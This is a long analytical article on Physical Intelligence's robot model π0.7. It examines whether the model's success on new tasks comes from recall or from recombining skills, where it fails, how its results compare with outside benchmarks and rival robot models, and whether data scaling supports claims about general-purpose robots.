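Physical Intelligence concedes in its technical report that, with such a large dataset, it is hard to be certain which tasks are new. The dataset may contain related skills under a different label or as an incidental part of another task. The model may be mostly "remixing" what it has learned, but the company argues that this is what compositional generalization means. It adds that the result is much the same for a user whether a behavior is entirely new or a new combination of familiar parts.

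The point about the definition is fair. A mushroom omelet is a new dish for a cook who has made plain omelets and fried mushrooms, even if it requires no new hand movements. But the reply works only if the model is combining parts, rather than following a recording of nearly the whole job.

A robot that depends on near-identical recordings of a task will fail at any chore for which it has no such recording. That matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to buy a robot for other chores, though not to someone who only wants it to load this air fryer.

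The Decoder compares this to the dispute over data contamination in language models. A model that does well on an exam may have worked out the answers, or its training text may have included the questions. Software can find exact copies by searching the text for the same run of words, but paraphrased questions are harder to find. Robot recordings are more like paraphrases, since no two contain quite the same pictures and joint positions, so someone has to decide how similar a recording can be to a task before the task no longer counts as new.

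Memorization also helps a robot less than it helps a test-taker. A memorized exam answer is correct wherever the exam is given, but a recorded series of joint positions opens an air fryer only if the arm is the same kind and the fryer is in nearly the same place.

### Recall, recombination or a new movement?

There are at least three ways to read the air fryer result. In recall, π0.7 reproduces a recording of nearly the same job. In recombination, it joins parts of different jobs, such as opening a drawer and picking up a vegetable. A new movement would be one that resembles nothing in any recording. These readings lead to different predictions:

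| Test | Recall | Recombination | New movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction for the whole job | Works, if a recording covers the whole job | May fail, because the model has to find the order of steps | No clear prediction |
| Familiar objects paired in an unfamiliar way | The robot falls back on the usual pairing | Works | No clear prediction |
| Retraining without the air fryer episodes | Much worse | About the same, if other recordings show the parts | About the same |
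| Most similar movements in the training data | From one or two recordings | From many recordings | None are close |

The evidence suggests that π0.7 wasn't recalling the whole job. It didn't finish from a one-line instruction, and a model with a complete recording to follow should have needed less help. It also couldn't have replayed the Franka arm's joint positions, because the arm it was controlling had a different number of joints. Physical Intelligence says the kitchen environment in the coached tests was new, so the model had to use its cameras to find the handle.

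The reversed chores are better evidence against recall than the air fryer task, because a robot that only recalled the closest recordings would have done the familiar chore instead. π0.7 did much better than the older models, though it needed generated pictures for the microwave job. Without published numbers, it isn't clear how often it still did the familiar chore.

The shirt test also counts against simple recall, because the folding recordings came from another robot and the recordings of the two UR5e arms showed other jobs. The company's experiment removing the most varied fifth of its data doesn't show whether the model was recalling its training or doing something new, because that fifth may have included near copies of the test tasks.

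There is little evidence that the model produced new movements. The best candidate is the UR5e's vertical grip, but the arms may have used the same grip in other tasks. Web data is unlikely to supply new movements. Pictures and text can teach a model what an air fryer is and where its handle is likely to be, but they contain no joint positions, and the RT-2 paper found that web data gave that model no new motions.

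Recombination is therefore the best explanation of the air fryer result, but the model may have combined large pieces of tasks it had already learned. A robot that has often put vegetables in drawers and now puts one in an air fryer has mainly replaced one container with another. Toasting a bagel would be a more impressive combination, but the company hasn't described a similar search for recordings close to that task.

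### A lookup table of movements

The difference between recall and recombination is partly a matter of length. Diffusion policies are robot controllers that turn noise into movements, much as π0.7's action expert does. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) proposes that they essentially memorize a lookup table, finding the training picture most similar to the current camera image and outputting the movement that went with it. When the researchers showed such a network pictures of cats and dogs, it still produced a sequence of movements from its training data.

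They also built a robot controller that explicitly works this way, with a stored list of movements and one network that finds the closest picture. They argue that memorization is useful because a robot that keeps looking up its next movement can react to changes using only stored movements.

These controllers had learned from a small number of demonstrations, so π0.7 may not work the same way. If it did, it would still start a new chunk every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so a five-minute job would take 600 to 1,000 chunks. Following a single recording throughout would be recall, but if the chunks for the handle came from drawer recordings and those for the potato from recordings of someone clearing a counter, the robot would be recombining skills, even though it had memorized every movement.

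Physical Intelligence could measure how closely a successful attempt follows particular training episodes without training another model. For each chunk of the attempt, it could search the training data for the most similar chunks and note which episodes they came from. The result would depend on how it measured similarity, especially between different robots, but a long run of matches from one episode would be hard to explain except as recall.

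### What other robot models do

Research on other VLAs gives good reason to take the possibility of recall seriously. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard LIBERO test uses the same tasks as its training data, with objects moved so slightly that the change is hard to see. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all score above 90% on it. When the researchers moved the objects further or changed the task, success rates fell sharply. On one set of tasks with new object positions, π0.5 scored 38%, while the other two scored 0%.

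Some of the failures look very much like replay. After the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it made nearly the same movement as before. In another case, a model could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction.

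That last failure resembles π0.7's trouble with a one-line instruction. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Scene, Different Task* that having a coach give the steps separately isn't always enough to solve it. They fine-tuned π0.5 on recordings of a robot picking up a cube and putting it on a plate of the same color. The recordings included cubes and plates in all four colors but only the four matching combinations, which left 12 new ones, such as putting the blue cube on the green plate.

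| Training method for π0.5 | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, simulation | 100% | 8.4% |
| Separate instructions for each skill, simulation | 100% | 25.7% |
| The researchers' method, simulation | 99.0% | 84.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, real robot | 19 of 20 | 9 of 60 |
| The researchers' method, real robot | 19 of 20 | 43 of 60 |

A robot that always picked up the right cube and chose a plate at random would succeed 25% of the time. With ordinary fine-tuning, the robot did much worse, so it was choosing the wrong plate out of habit. In one attempt on the real robot, it correctly picked up the blue cube but put it on the blue plate.

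The researchers' method trains on the same recordings, but it sometimes keeps a camera picture and changes the instruction to a new combination, such as "pick the blue cube and place it on the green plate". No recording shows the right movement for that picture and instruction. But other recordings show a robot placing something on the green plate, and the method trains the network to represent the current step in a way that also works for those recordings. The large improvement shows that the recordings already contained the necessary skills and that ordinary training had not made them reusable.

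π0.7's training may achieve something similar on a larger scale, since its subtask labels pair the same action with many scenes and surrounding tasks. Putting dishes in the trash is its closest equivalent to the cube test, as both pair a familiar object with an unfamiliar destination.

Two other papers looked at where models fail on such combinations. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), each object appeared in three of five regions during training. SmolVLA, a small open model, succeeded 44% of the time when an object was in a region where it had appeared in training and 0% when it was in one of the other regions, where the model no longer reliably approached the right object. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) describes a similar problem but found that the model could often still perform the skills. On a real robot, success rose by up to 75 percentage points when software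 guided the gripper near the correct target and then let the unchanged model take over.

Subgoal images may similarly help π0.7 by guiding the gripper to the air fryer's handle, where the model can use movements it learned with other handles.

A robot can also succeed with a new object because an old movement works on it. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) made containers in LIBERO 8 to 25 times heavier, in some tests by filling a mug with visible coffee or a bowl with soup. People lift heavier objects more slowly. Most of the six models lifted them as before, and success rates fell. π0.5's rate fell from 90% to 77% when the contents were visible. Two other models lifted the full containers faster. LIBERO's containers are all light, so that training data would not have taught the models to be careful. Still, the result shows why success with a sweet potato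 doesn't prove that the robot adapted its movement to it.

None of these studies tested π0.7, and most used narrowly fine-tuned models. But they show that a model can learn all the parts of a task and still fail to combine them, so π0.7's success with coaching wasn't guaranteed.

### Tests that could settle it

The most direct test would be to retrain π0.7 without the suspect recordings. Physical Intelligence could do this in stages, first removing every episode with an air fryer, including the DROID clips and any videos of people, then everything with a pull-out basket, and finally all drawers. If performance collapsed after the first stage, the model was relying on the few air fryer recordings. If it held up until the drawers were removed, the model had been applying what it learned from drawers.

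A single retrained model might do better or worse by chance, so the company would need to train at least one comparison model at each stage, with the same amount of unrelated data removed. It should also give every model the same instructions at the same points in the job, so that better coaching of one model couldn't hide a difference between them. This would be expensive, but the company has already retrained π0.7 several times for its experiments on data quality and variety, so it is within its means.

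The other option is to let outsiders choose the tasks after training has finished. They could build an object that no home contains, such as a box that opens only when the robot turns a handle and slides a panel at the same time. The training data could not include a recording of that object, though it might include recordings of similar parts. Testers would also have to fix the list of tasks in advance and report all the results, or they could end up showing only the tasks that suited the model.

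Outsiders can't see the training data, however, so they couldn't tell whether the robot succeeded because it had trained on something very similar. Physical Intelligence would have to search for the most similar recordings for every task on the list, including the ones the robot failed. If the success rate fell steeply as the closest recording became less similar to the task, the model would be relying mainly on recall. A success rate that stayed high on tasks whose parts appeared only in separate recordings would be much stronger evidence that the model combines what it has learned than the single air fryer example is.

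## Where does it fail, and who has checked the results?

Physical Intelligence writes that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, but 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

The company doesn't say which tests the 60 to 80% range covers. The only success rate it states in its text for a new task, or a new pairing of task and robot, is 80%, for folding a T-shirt with two UR5e arms. That is the top of the range, and the robot had the help of subgoal images. "Success" also means a finished job in some tests and a single correctly followed instruction in others.

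### Six steps at 80%

Suppose a job has six unfamiliar steps, and the robot succeeds at each one 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, it gets all six right 0.8⁶ of the time, or about 26%. A second try at each failed step would help a lot:

| Success rate per step | All six steps, one try each | All six steps, up to two tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 35% |
| 80% | 26% | 78% |
| 90% | 53% | 94% |

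But a retry helps only if the robot notices the failure and can still do the step, as it can after missing a handle but not after breaking an egg. If only half of the failures allow a second try, the success rate per step rises from 80% to 88%, and the robot finishes the whole job 46% of the time. A robot that has misunderstood an instruction may also repeat its mistake when it tries again.

The company's figures probably include some retries already, since a robot can usually try a failed grasp again before time runs out. The figures are also for whole tasks, so a robot that finishes a four-step job 70% of the time must get each step right about 91% of the time. The 26% figure is therefore a better guide to six separate unfamiliar chores than to one chore with six steps.

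Partial credit can make the same robot look much better. If it continues after a failed step, it averages 80% task progress but finishes only 26% of its jobs. If the first failure ends the job, as when an air fryer won't open, it completes about three of the six steps on average, or 49%.

### Known kinds of failure

| Kind of failure | Example | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Long jobs from one instruction | Loading an air fryer | Giving the steps one at a time |
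| Sensitivity to wording | An early air fryer test with a 5% success rate | Rewording the instructions |
| Words alone not being enough | Moving food from a microwave to a fridge | Generated pictures of each step |
| Unfamiliar pairing of task and robot | Folding a T-shirt with the UR5e pair, which failed in one attempt in five | Generated pictures, though the 80% success rate already includes them |

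The first kind of failure also occurs in tasks other than using the air fryer. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, says in an April 2026 article carried by BusinessGhana that the robot can't make toast on request but usually manages when someone walks it through the steps.

In the same article, Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, says that spending about half an hour improving how the task was explained raised the success rate from 5% to 95%. Both numbers are outside the 60 to 80% range, so the success rate on a new task may depend as much on the person writing the instructions as on the model. Shi blames the 5% on the team's prompts, but a customer would have the same trouble wording the instructions.

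The company's researchers also can't reliably predict which new tasks π0.7 will manage. Shi says it is very hard to tell "where it will succeed or fail". Her colleague Ashwin Balakrishna says he can usually guess what a model will do if he knows its training data well, but π0.7 surprised him. He bought a set of gears at random and asked the robot to rotate one, and "it just worked".

This story is encouraging, but if people who know the training data can't predict a success, they probably can't predict a failure either. A customer would therefore have to try each new chore, perhaps with several wordings, before relying on the robot to do it.

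The story also raises a question about how Physical Intelligence chose its tests, because spinning a gear set is one of the short new tasks in the technical report. The company doesn't explain how it chose these tasks. If researchers tried many objects informally and then formally tested the ones that worked, the results would overstate how well π0.7 does on a new task picked at random.

### What the tests leave out

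Every robot arm in the experiments had a gripper with two parallel fingers, so the results don't show whether π0.7 could control a five-fingered hand or a suction cup. A new hand could be harder to control than a new arm, because the model would have to learn different ways of holding things as well as reaching them.

The new kitchen jobs lasted up to five minutes. Physical Intelligence reports no test in which π0.7 worked through a long list of unfamiliar chores for hours without help. Small failures can accumulate over that time. For example, a cupboard door left open can block a later task, and a dropped potato could stop the robot for the rest of the day if nobody is there to pick it up.

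The company also doesn't report any tests of safety around people. Its scoring rules penalize some kinds of clumsiness, such as bumping into a doorway, but they don't cover a child reaching across the counter or a person walking behind the robot. When the robot slices a zucchini, the knife is attached to a lanyard. Given the delays calculated earlier, the UR5e may continue a movement for up to 1.4 seconds after the scene changes. Separate safety systems could stop the arms sooner, but the technical report describes none.

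The company's customers have used its models in a wider range of settings. In its October 2026 announcement of the hosted service, Physical Intelligence shows a wheel loader filling a dump truck at a commercial site with nobody inside, and a two-armed robot smoothing the edges of parts after four days of work by the customer. But the company gives no success rates for these examples, and it isn't clear whether they use versions of π0.7. Customers can also fine-tune the models for their own jobs, so the examples are weak evidence of what π0.7 can do without further training. Some customers had network connection problems, which matter for any robot whose model runs in a remote data center.

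### Who ran the tests

Physical Intelligence ran all the published tests of π0.7 itself. It compared the model with its own earlier models, with versions of π0.7 that lacked some of the data or labels, and with its own operators. It did not include another company's model, so the comparisons can show that π0.7 is better than π0.6 but not how it ranks among robot models in general.

The company's charts mostly show bars, and its text gives the number of attempts only for the human operators, so small differences are hard to interpret. If a bar at 70% represents seven successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. With 70 successes in 100, it narrows to about 60% to 78%. The company also doesn't say whether the people scoring the attempts knew which model was controlling the robot. This matters most for judgments such as how neatly a shirt is folded.

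These weaknesses are less serious where the gap between π0.7 and the older models is large. Physical Intelligence says the older models performed very poorly in the coached kitchen jobs, and a few generous scores for π0.7 are unlikely to explain the difference.

According to the article carried by BusinessGhana, the team acknowledged that robotics doesn't really have standardized benchmarks, which makes its claims hard for others to check. This is only partly true, because *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) had already described a way for outsiders to test general robot models on real robots. Karl Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine worked on both *RoboArena* and π0.7.

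In RoboArena, evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and scenes. A central server assigns each evaluator two models without revealing which they are. The evaluator runs both on the same task, from starting conditions as similar as possible, then scores each model's progress from 0 to 100 and says which was better and why.

To turn these preferences into a ranking, the researchers started from the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each robot model an ability score *θ* and assumes that

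*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*A − *θ*B))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the time, and a model whose score is higher by 1 should win about 73% of the time. This assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, but a good model and a bad one can look alike on a very hard task because both fail. Atreya and colleagues therefore added estimates of how hard each group of tasks is and how well each model suits each group.

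They checked the method by having all seven models attempt all 612 tasks, 4,284 attempts in total. The rankings from paired comparisons matched these full results much better than the conventional test that Pertsch and colleagues had used in their work on FAST. That test had 17 tasks and 44 attempts per model. A small set of tasks chosen in advance can therefore rank general models wrongly, even when experts choose it. Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on a wider range of tasks, but it still chose them itself.

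RoboArena also lets a company keep its model on its own server, so Physical Intelligence could enter π0.7 without releasing the weights. But the experiments used only a one-armed Franka robot, so they couldn't test shirt folding with two arms. Evaluators also choose different tasks, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a single change, such as moving a camera.

Other shared tests now exist. In September 2026, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) announced a robot model with public weights and reported the highest success rate so far on one of them, the public leaderboard RoboLab-120. A π0.7 result on such a leaderboard would at least allow comparison with other companies' models.

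### Can outsiders test π0.7?

Outsiders can't download π0.7. It isn't in *openpi*, Physical Intelligence's public repository, although the company said when it released π0 that it wanted anyone to be able to experiment with fine-tuning that model for their own robots. As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a test of π0.7.

The hosted service may not change this much. The main claims about π0.7 concern what it can do without fine-tuning, and Physical Intelligence doesn't say whether customers can test an unmodified model.

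Outside researchers could discover how often π0.5 follows habits instead of instructions because its weights are public. They can't examine π0.7 in the same way, so the lack of published outside evidence of such weaknesses doesn't mean π0.7 has overcome them.

### Outside tests of the older models

The closest outside evidence comes from tests of π0.7's predecessors. RoboArena compared seven models, and the strongest was a version of π0 that used FAST tokens and had further training on DROID. A version of π0 that used flow matching, as π0.7 does, ranked lower. But both models predate knowledge insulation, and RoboArena's original tests didn't include π0.5.

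In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) tested π0 and π0.5 in simulation, without fine-tuning them on the test tasks. Their collection has more than 230,000 indoor scenes, and the robot has to do simple tasks such as picking up an object or opening a drawer. The standards are lenient, since lifting an object by 1 cm counts as picking it up and opening a drawer by 15% counts as opening it. The researchers also made sure that the robot could physically do every task.

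Newer models did better than older ones, but small changes to the wording or the arm's starting position could cause large drops in success, especially for the earlier models. Blocking a camera could also hurt performance. The simulated results had a correlation of 0.96 with results on real robots, so models that did better in simulation generally did better in reality too. However, a model with a 20% success rate in simulation wouldn't necessarily have the same rate on a real robot.

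AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, a page of news summaries, gives π0.5 a score of 20.5% on MolmoSpaces. The figure comes from Multiverse Computing, which was promoting a smaller version of π0.5 that it says scored 30.8%. Kim and colleagues, who plot their main results as bars, have not confirmed the 20.5% figure.

*MolmoB0T* (2026) includes another test, with ten robot tasks, each pairing an object, such as a spoon or a mug, with a tray or a box. π0.5 succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts, π0 in 1, and the paper's own model in 27. π0.5 succeeded in four of six attempts with the spoon but in none of the 12 with a copper mug or a timer.

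| Test of π0.5 | Who reported it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Moving unfamiliar kinds of objects into a drawer | Physical Intelligence | 94% |
| RoboLab's simulated tasks, with ordinary instructions | The RoboLab team | 28.0% |
| Ten jobs with trays and boxes | *MolmoB0T* | 27% |
| MolmoSpaces | Multiverse Computing, according to AIAIAI.FYI | 20.5% |

The gap shows how much a success rate can depend on who chooses the tasks, the robot and the surroundings. It doesn't show that Physical Intelligence exaggerated its result, because the outside tests used different tasks, and two of them were in simulation, although π0.5 had learned mainly from real robots. The tray and box test and Kim and colleagues' simulations also used versions of π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID, not the model from the company's own experiments.

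π0.7 would probably do better than π0.5 in these tests, since the outside results agree with Physical Intelligence that its newer models are improving. They give much less reason to expect a success rate of 60 to 80% on tasks that someone else has chosen.

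## Will recombining skills bring general-purpose robots sooner?

A general-purpose robot has to do jobs that its makers never planned for, and nobody can record demonstrations of all of them. Physical Intelligence argues that a model which recombines skills well enough would let people "prompt, coach, and explain things to a robot" instead. Its case rests on three claims:

- Each new skill puts many new tasks within reach, because the robot can combine it with the skills it already has.
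- A new task needs instructions, not demonstrations.
- People can record skills on cheap, light arms and then use them on industrial ones.

If all three claims are true, each new task should take fewer resources than the one before. Sergey Levine states the first claim most strongly in the article carried by BusinessGhana, saying that once a model starts remixing what it has learned, "the capabilities are going up more than linearly with the amount of data".

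### How combinations multiply

Thirty skills can form 27,000 sequences of three, and a 31st skill adds 2,791 more. If even one in a thousand of those new sequences is a useful chore, the robot gains almost three chores. At the same rate, a robot with 100 skills gains about 30 chores from the next skill. A robot that can't recombine skills gains only one chore from each new skill, however many it already has.

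More data doesn't bring new skills at a constant rate, though. Operators record common movements such as picking up a cup over and over, and unfamiliar ones become harder to find. Here is an invented example in which the number of skills grows only with the square root of the recording time:

| Hours of recordings | Skills | Sequences of two | Sequences of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 900 | 27,000 |
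| 4,000 | 60 | 3,600 | 216,000 |
| 16,000 | 120 | 14,400 | 1,728,000 |

With 16 times as much data, the robot has 16 times as many two-skill sequences, which is linear growth, and 64 times as many three-skill sequences. If the number of skills grows with the hours *D* as *D*^*a*, the number of sequences of *k* skills grows as *D*^(*ak*), which is faster than linear whenever *a* × *k* is greater than 1. So Levine could be right even if new skills are hard to find, as long as most useful jobs combine several skills.

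Transfer between robots saves work in a similar way. A company with five kinds of robots and 40 jobs needs 200 sets of recordings if every robot learns every job separately. If the jobs transfer, it needs 40 sets, plus perhaps one for each robot to learn how its own arms move, or 45 in all. Physical Intelligence says demonstrations are much harder and more expensive to collect on industrial arms than on light ones.

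The company's main evidence for this is that π0.7 folded a T-shirt with the UR5e pair. But a T-shirt weighs almost nothing, so the test didn't use the strength that people buy industrial arms for. A light arm can't lift a heavy metal part, so recordings from it can't show how to swing the part and stop it in time.

### Do the combinations work?

This counting assumes that a robot with three skills can also use them one after another in a new job, which other robot models often can't do. The fine-tuned π0.5 had handled every color of cube and plate, but it managed only 8.4% of the new pairings in simulation.

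π0.7 does much better, with the 60 to 80% success rate that the company reports for new tasks. But longer jobs make the count more impressive and the robot less reliable. Thirty skills form 729 million sequences of six, yet a robot that gets each step right 80% of the time would get through only about a quarter of such jobs without a retry.

Robots with the same average success rate can also differ in how useful they are. Two robots could both average 70% across 1,000 new chores. One might do 700 of them every time and never manage the other 300, while the other might fail at every chore three times in ten. An owner could use the first robot by learning which chores to give it, but would have to watch the second all the time. Physical Intelligence's range fits either pattern, or anything in between.

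### Testing the claim about growth

No experiment in the π0.7 report measures whether ability grows faster than linearly with data. The laundry experiment used four amounts of data but tested one familiar task. The experiment that removed the most varied recordings used only two amounts, all of the robot data and 80% of it. Levine may have had internal results in mind, but the article doesn't give any.

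Physical Intelligence came closest to testing whether the number of tasks a model can do grows faster than its training data when it trained a model without a random 20% of the data. If the number of tasks grows as *D*^1.5, where *D* is the amount of data, removing 20% of the data should reduce it by about 28%, compared with 20% if growth is linear. Physical Intelligence would need to test hundreds of tasks to detect that difference, and it tested only a few.

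A proper experiment could work like this:

1. Before training, outsiders draw several hundred chores at random from a survey of what people want robots to do.
2. Engineers train models of the same size on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the data, chosen at random.
3. Evaluators count the chores that each model completes in at least nine of ten attempts, without further training.
4. They check whether each doubling of the data more than doubles the count.

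If *D* doubles between counts, then counts of 10, 20, 40 and 80 would mean that ability grows linearly with *D*, while 10, 25, 63 and 156 would mean that it grows roughly as *D*^1.3.

Even that result wouldn't prove that the model was recombining skills, because the length of the jobs alone can produce the same pattern. If a robot's success rate per step rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, its success rate on six-step jobs rises from 5% to 12%, 26% and 53%. Each 10-point gain per step adds about twice as many points to the whole-job rate as the one before. Evaluators would also need to report success rates on single steps and include familiar jobs of the same length for comparison.

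The best public evidence on how data affects success comes from a competitor, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. Xiaomi (2026) trained its robot model Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on increasing amounts of data and tested it on real robots in unfamiliar surroundings with unfamiliar objects. The success rate rose steadily and showed no sign of leveling off. But this doesn't show that success rises faster than linearly with data, and the test covered new places and objects rather than new kinds of jobs.

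### Is there enough data?

Levine compares π0.7 to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that surprised researchers with a story about unicorns in the Andes. Language models later improved enormously, partly because developers could train them on much more text from the internet. No comparable collection of robot movement data exists. The article carried by BusinessGhana raises this objection and says that clever prompting can't fully make up for the lack of data.

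Nobody knows how much data would be enough. Yao Maoqing of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot estimates it may take 100 million hours. That is 1,000 times what Xiaomi used for the first stage of its training, and about 200 times the total Generalist AI had reached by April 2026. One person can steer a robot for perhaps 2,000 hours a year, so recording 100 million hours would take 50,000 people a year. At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages alone would come to $2 billion.

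One reply is that a model that recombines skills well should need fewer hours of data, because it learns more from each hour. This is reasonable, but it relies on the untested claim about growth. Physical Intelligence can also point out that π0.7 learns not only from good demonstrations but also from videos of people, failed attempts and recordings from other laboratories.

Robots at work could supply much of the rest. If 10,000 robots each worked 3,000 hours a year, they would produce 100 million hours of data in a little over three years. But a model probably learns less from a laundry robot's thousandth hour of folding shirts than from its first. Since variety seems to matter so much for new tasks, the total number of hours is a poor guide to how close a company is to having enough data.

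π0.7 also depends on human annotators to label its data. Xiaomi considered manual labeling infeasible for 100,000 hours of data and had a vision-language model write the descriptions. Physical Intelligence would probably have to automate more of its labeling to use its method on that scale. The hard part would be judging quality, such as whether a shirt is neatly folded.

### Dull chores and dependable ones

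Levine also expects critics to call the tasks in demonstrations of generalization "kind of boring" because the robot isn't doing a backflip. He replies that generalization will always look less dramatic than a choreographed stunt but is more useful. He is right, because engineers can spend months preparing one backflip on one floor without learning much about whether the robot could put away the groceries.

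Customers are more likely to complain that a robot fails too often than that it has too few skills. In *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, a blog post about a Google model, O'Shei (2026) argues that the number of skills seldom decides whether a factory adopts a robot. A robot that misses a corner while folding cloth can try again, but a bracket dropped on a car assembly line stops the station and holds up everything behind it. According to O'Shei, production managers want thousands of cycles in a row without an unhandled error or manual reset.

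That is a very high standard. Take a robot that handles 165 items an hour for eight hours, or 1,320 items per shift:

| Success rate per item | Average failures per shift | Chance of 1,000 items in a row without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 264 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 132 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 13 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1.3 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.13 | 90% |

The top row shows the best success rate that Physical Intelligence reports for new tasks. This factory needs a robot that succeeds at one job 99.99% of the time, so a robot that could do a thousand new jobs with 80% success would be of no use to it.

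Failed attempts matter less in homes than in factories. A robot that takes three tries to pick up a sock is still useful if nobody has to wait for it. A household also has far more kinds of chores than a factory workstation, so the range of tasks a robot can do matters more in homes, where it also has to be safe around children and pets. For factories, Physical Intelligence could reply that engineers can fine-tune a general model until it is reliable at one job.

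A more modest version of the company's case is that recombination gives a model a better starting point. A model that succeeds at a new job 70% of the time without any training on it may need far fewer demonstrations to reach 99% than one that starts at zero. General-purpose robots could then arrive sooner even if they never do unfamiliar jobs reliably on the first day. To test this, engineers could fine-tune π0.5 and π0.7 on the same new jobs and compare how many hours of demonstrations each needs to reach 99%.

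### Recording without a robot

Xiaomi goes further than Physical Intelligence in using cheap equipment to record training data. People collected most of the data for Xiaomi's model with hand-held devices, without a robot arm. The recordings come from more than 1,700 settings, including homes, shops, industrial sites and outdoor spaces.

Xiaomi trained the model in two stages. In the first stage, software cut the 100,000 hours of recordings into short clips, and a vision-language model described how the gripper and the objects changed in each one. The robot model learned to produce the movements that led to those changes. In the second stage, Xiaomi trained the model to follow ordinary instructions and control real robots, using more than 7,200 hours of the company's own robot recordings from real homes, along with public robot data and some carefully labeled recordings from the hand-held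 devices.

After that, the model could do many household tasks in unfamiliar places. For complicated new jobs, however, Xiaomi still recorded demonstrations and fine-tuned the model. It did the same with π0.5 for comparison:

| New job | Xiaomi's model, under 10 hours | π0.5, under 10 hours | Xiaomi's model, under 40 hours | π0.5, under 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 70% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
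| Refilling a printer | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Loading laundry | 80% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Packing a box | 80% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 75% | 40% | 85% | 53% |

Xiaomi's model did better with an average of under 10 hours of demonstrations per job than π0.5 did with under 40. This supports the idea that broad training reduces the demonstrations a model needs to learn a new job. The success rates are all multiples of ten, so there may have been only ten attempts per job. If so, chance could explain why the model got worse at refilling printers when it had more data.

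Xiaomi's 75% is within π0.7's range of 60 to 80%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Xiaomi's model had several hours of demonstrations for each task, while π0.7 had none for its new tasks. Xiaomi's tasks may also have been harder than scooping rice or loading an air fryer.

Xiaomi also reports the best results so far on four simulated benchmarks, but its model's average success rate on one of them, RoboDojo, was just 13.93%. The next best model scored 8.80%.

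### Google's robots

Google DeepMind has developed its own line of general robot models since RT-2. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives separate scores for familiar conditions and several kinds of unfamiliar ones:

| Kind of test | Progress score, out of 1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 0.83 |
| New visual conditions | 0.81 |
| New instructions | 0.76 |
| New tasks | 0.70 |
| New actions | 0.54 |

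New actions lowered the model's scores the most and new visual conditions hardly affected them, which fits the RT-2 team's findings. The scores include partial credit for progress, so they can't be compared directly with π0.7's success rates, but both models do clearly worse on new tasks than on familiar ones.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next generation of Gemini Robotics in July. Its main model can walk a humanoid robot across a room and control a five-fingered hand well enough to tie knots, whereas Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 only with two-fingered grippers. A separate reasoning model plans the steps of jobs lasting several minutes, much like π0.7's high-level policy. It can also stop the robot when someone comes too close.

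Google makes a bolder claim about new robots than Physical Intelligence does. According to Parada, a smaller version of Google's model can adapt to a two-armed robot it has never controlled in a few hours, usually with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a very different shape and different sensors. The Google model does need those examples, whereas π0.7 could already control the UR5e arms before it folded shirts with them.

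Google released another version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026) presents it as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, states that the company's models can do tasks they weren't trained on, but gives no success rates.

### Learning from video

Video may be the closest thing robots have to an internet-scale record of movement. It shows how doors swing, how cloth hangs and what people do with their hands, though it contains no joint positions or motor commands. Several teams therefore start with a network that has learned to generate video and train it to control a robot. They often call the result a world action model, because it predicts both what the cameras will show next and how the robot should move.

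Ye, Ge and colleagues make the strongest claim for this approach in the title of their 2026 paper, *World Action Models Are Zero-Shot Policies*. Runway, a company known for its video generators, introduces a model of this kind in *Praxis-1*. Like Xiaomi's model, and unlike π0.7, the model has public weights, so outside researchers can test it.

Because π0.7's image generator is a separate network, engineers can replace it with a better one without rebuilding the whole system. But the generator may produce a picture of something the robot can't do. A world action model should have less trouble with this because it learns pictures and movements together. Still, two such models, LingBot-VA and FastWAM, were even worse than π0.5 at following instructions that conflicted with their usual behavior.

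No one can say which of these approaches is ahead, because the companies tested different robots on different jobs. Most of the companies, including Physical Intelligence, also combine several approaches.

### What Physical Intelligence offers customers

Physical Intelligence opened a hosted service in October 2026. Customers upload recordings, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and use it to control their own robots over the internet. The company says general models greatly reduce the data and effort needed to adapt a robot to a new task. This is the more modest version of its case, since customers are still expected to supply data.

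The design of the service doesn't show that zero-shot ability has failed. Many customers have jobs or machines, such as a wheel loader, that are far from anything in π0.7's tests. Others want one job done very reliably, and fine-tuning is a sensible way to achieve that. But if instructions alone were enough for most paying customers, the company could have built its service around a model that needs only instructions.

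Physical Intelligence's partners seem to run into problems that instructions alone wouldn't solve. The company's examples include a garment that was inside out, a food ingredient that kept falling out of the scoop and a part that landed in the wrong position. The company also writes that robotic construction, surgery and warehouse work each require "an entire company". A general model could save those companies from developing robot intelligence from scratch, but they would still have to build the equipment and make it work for their customers.

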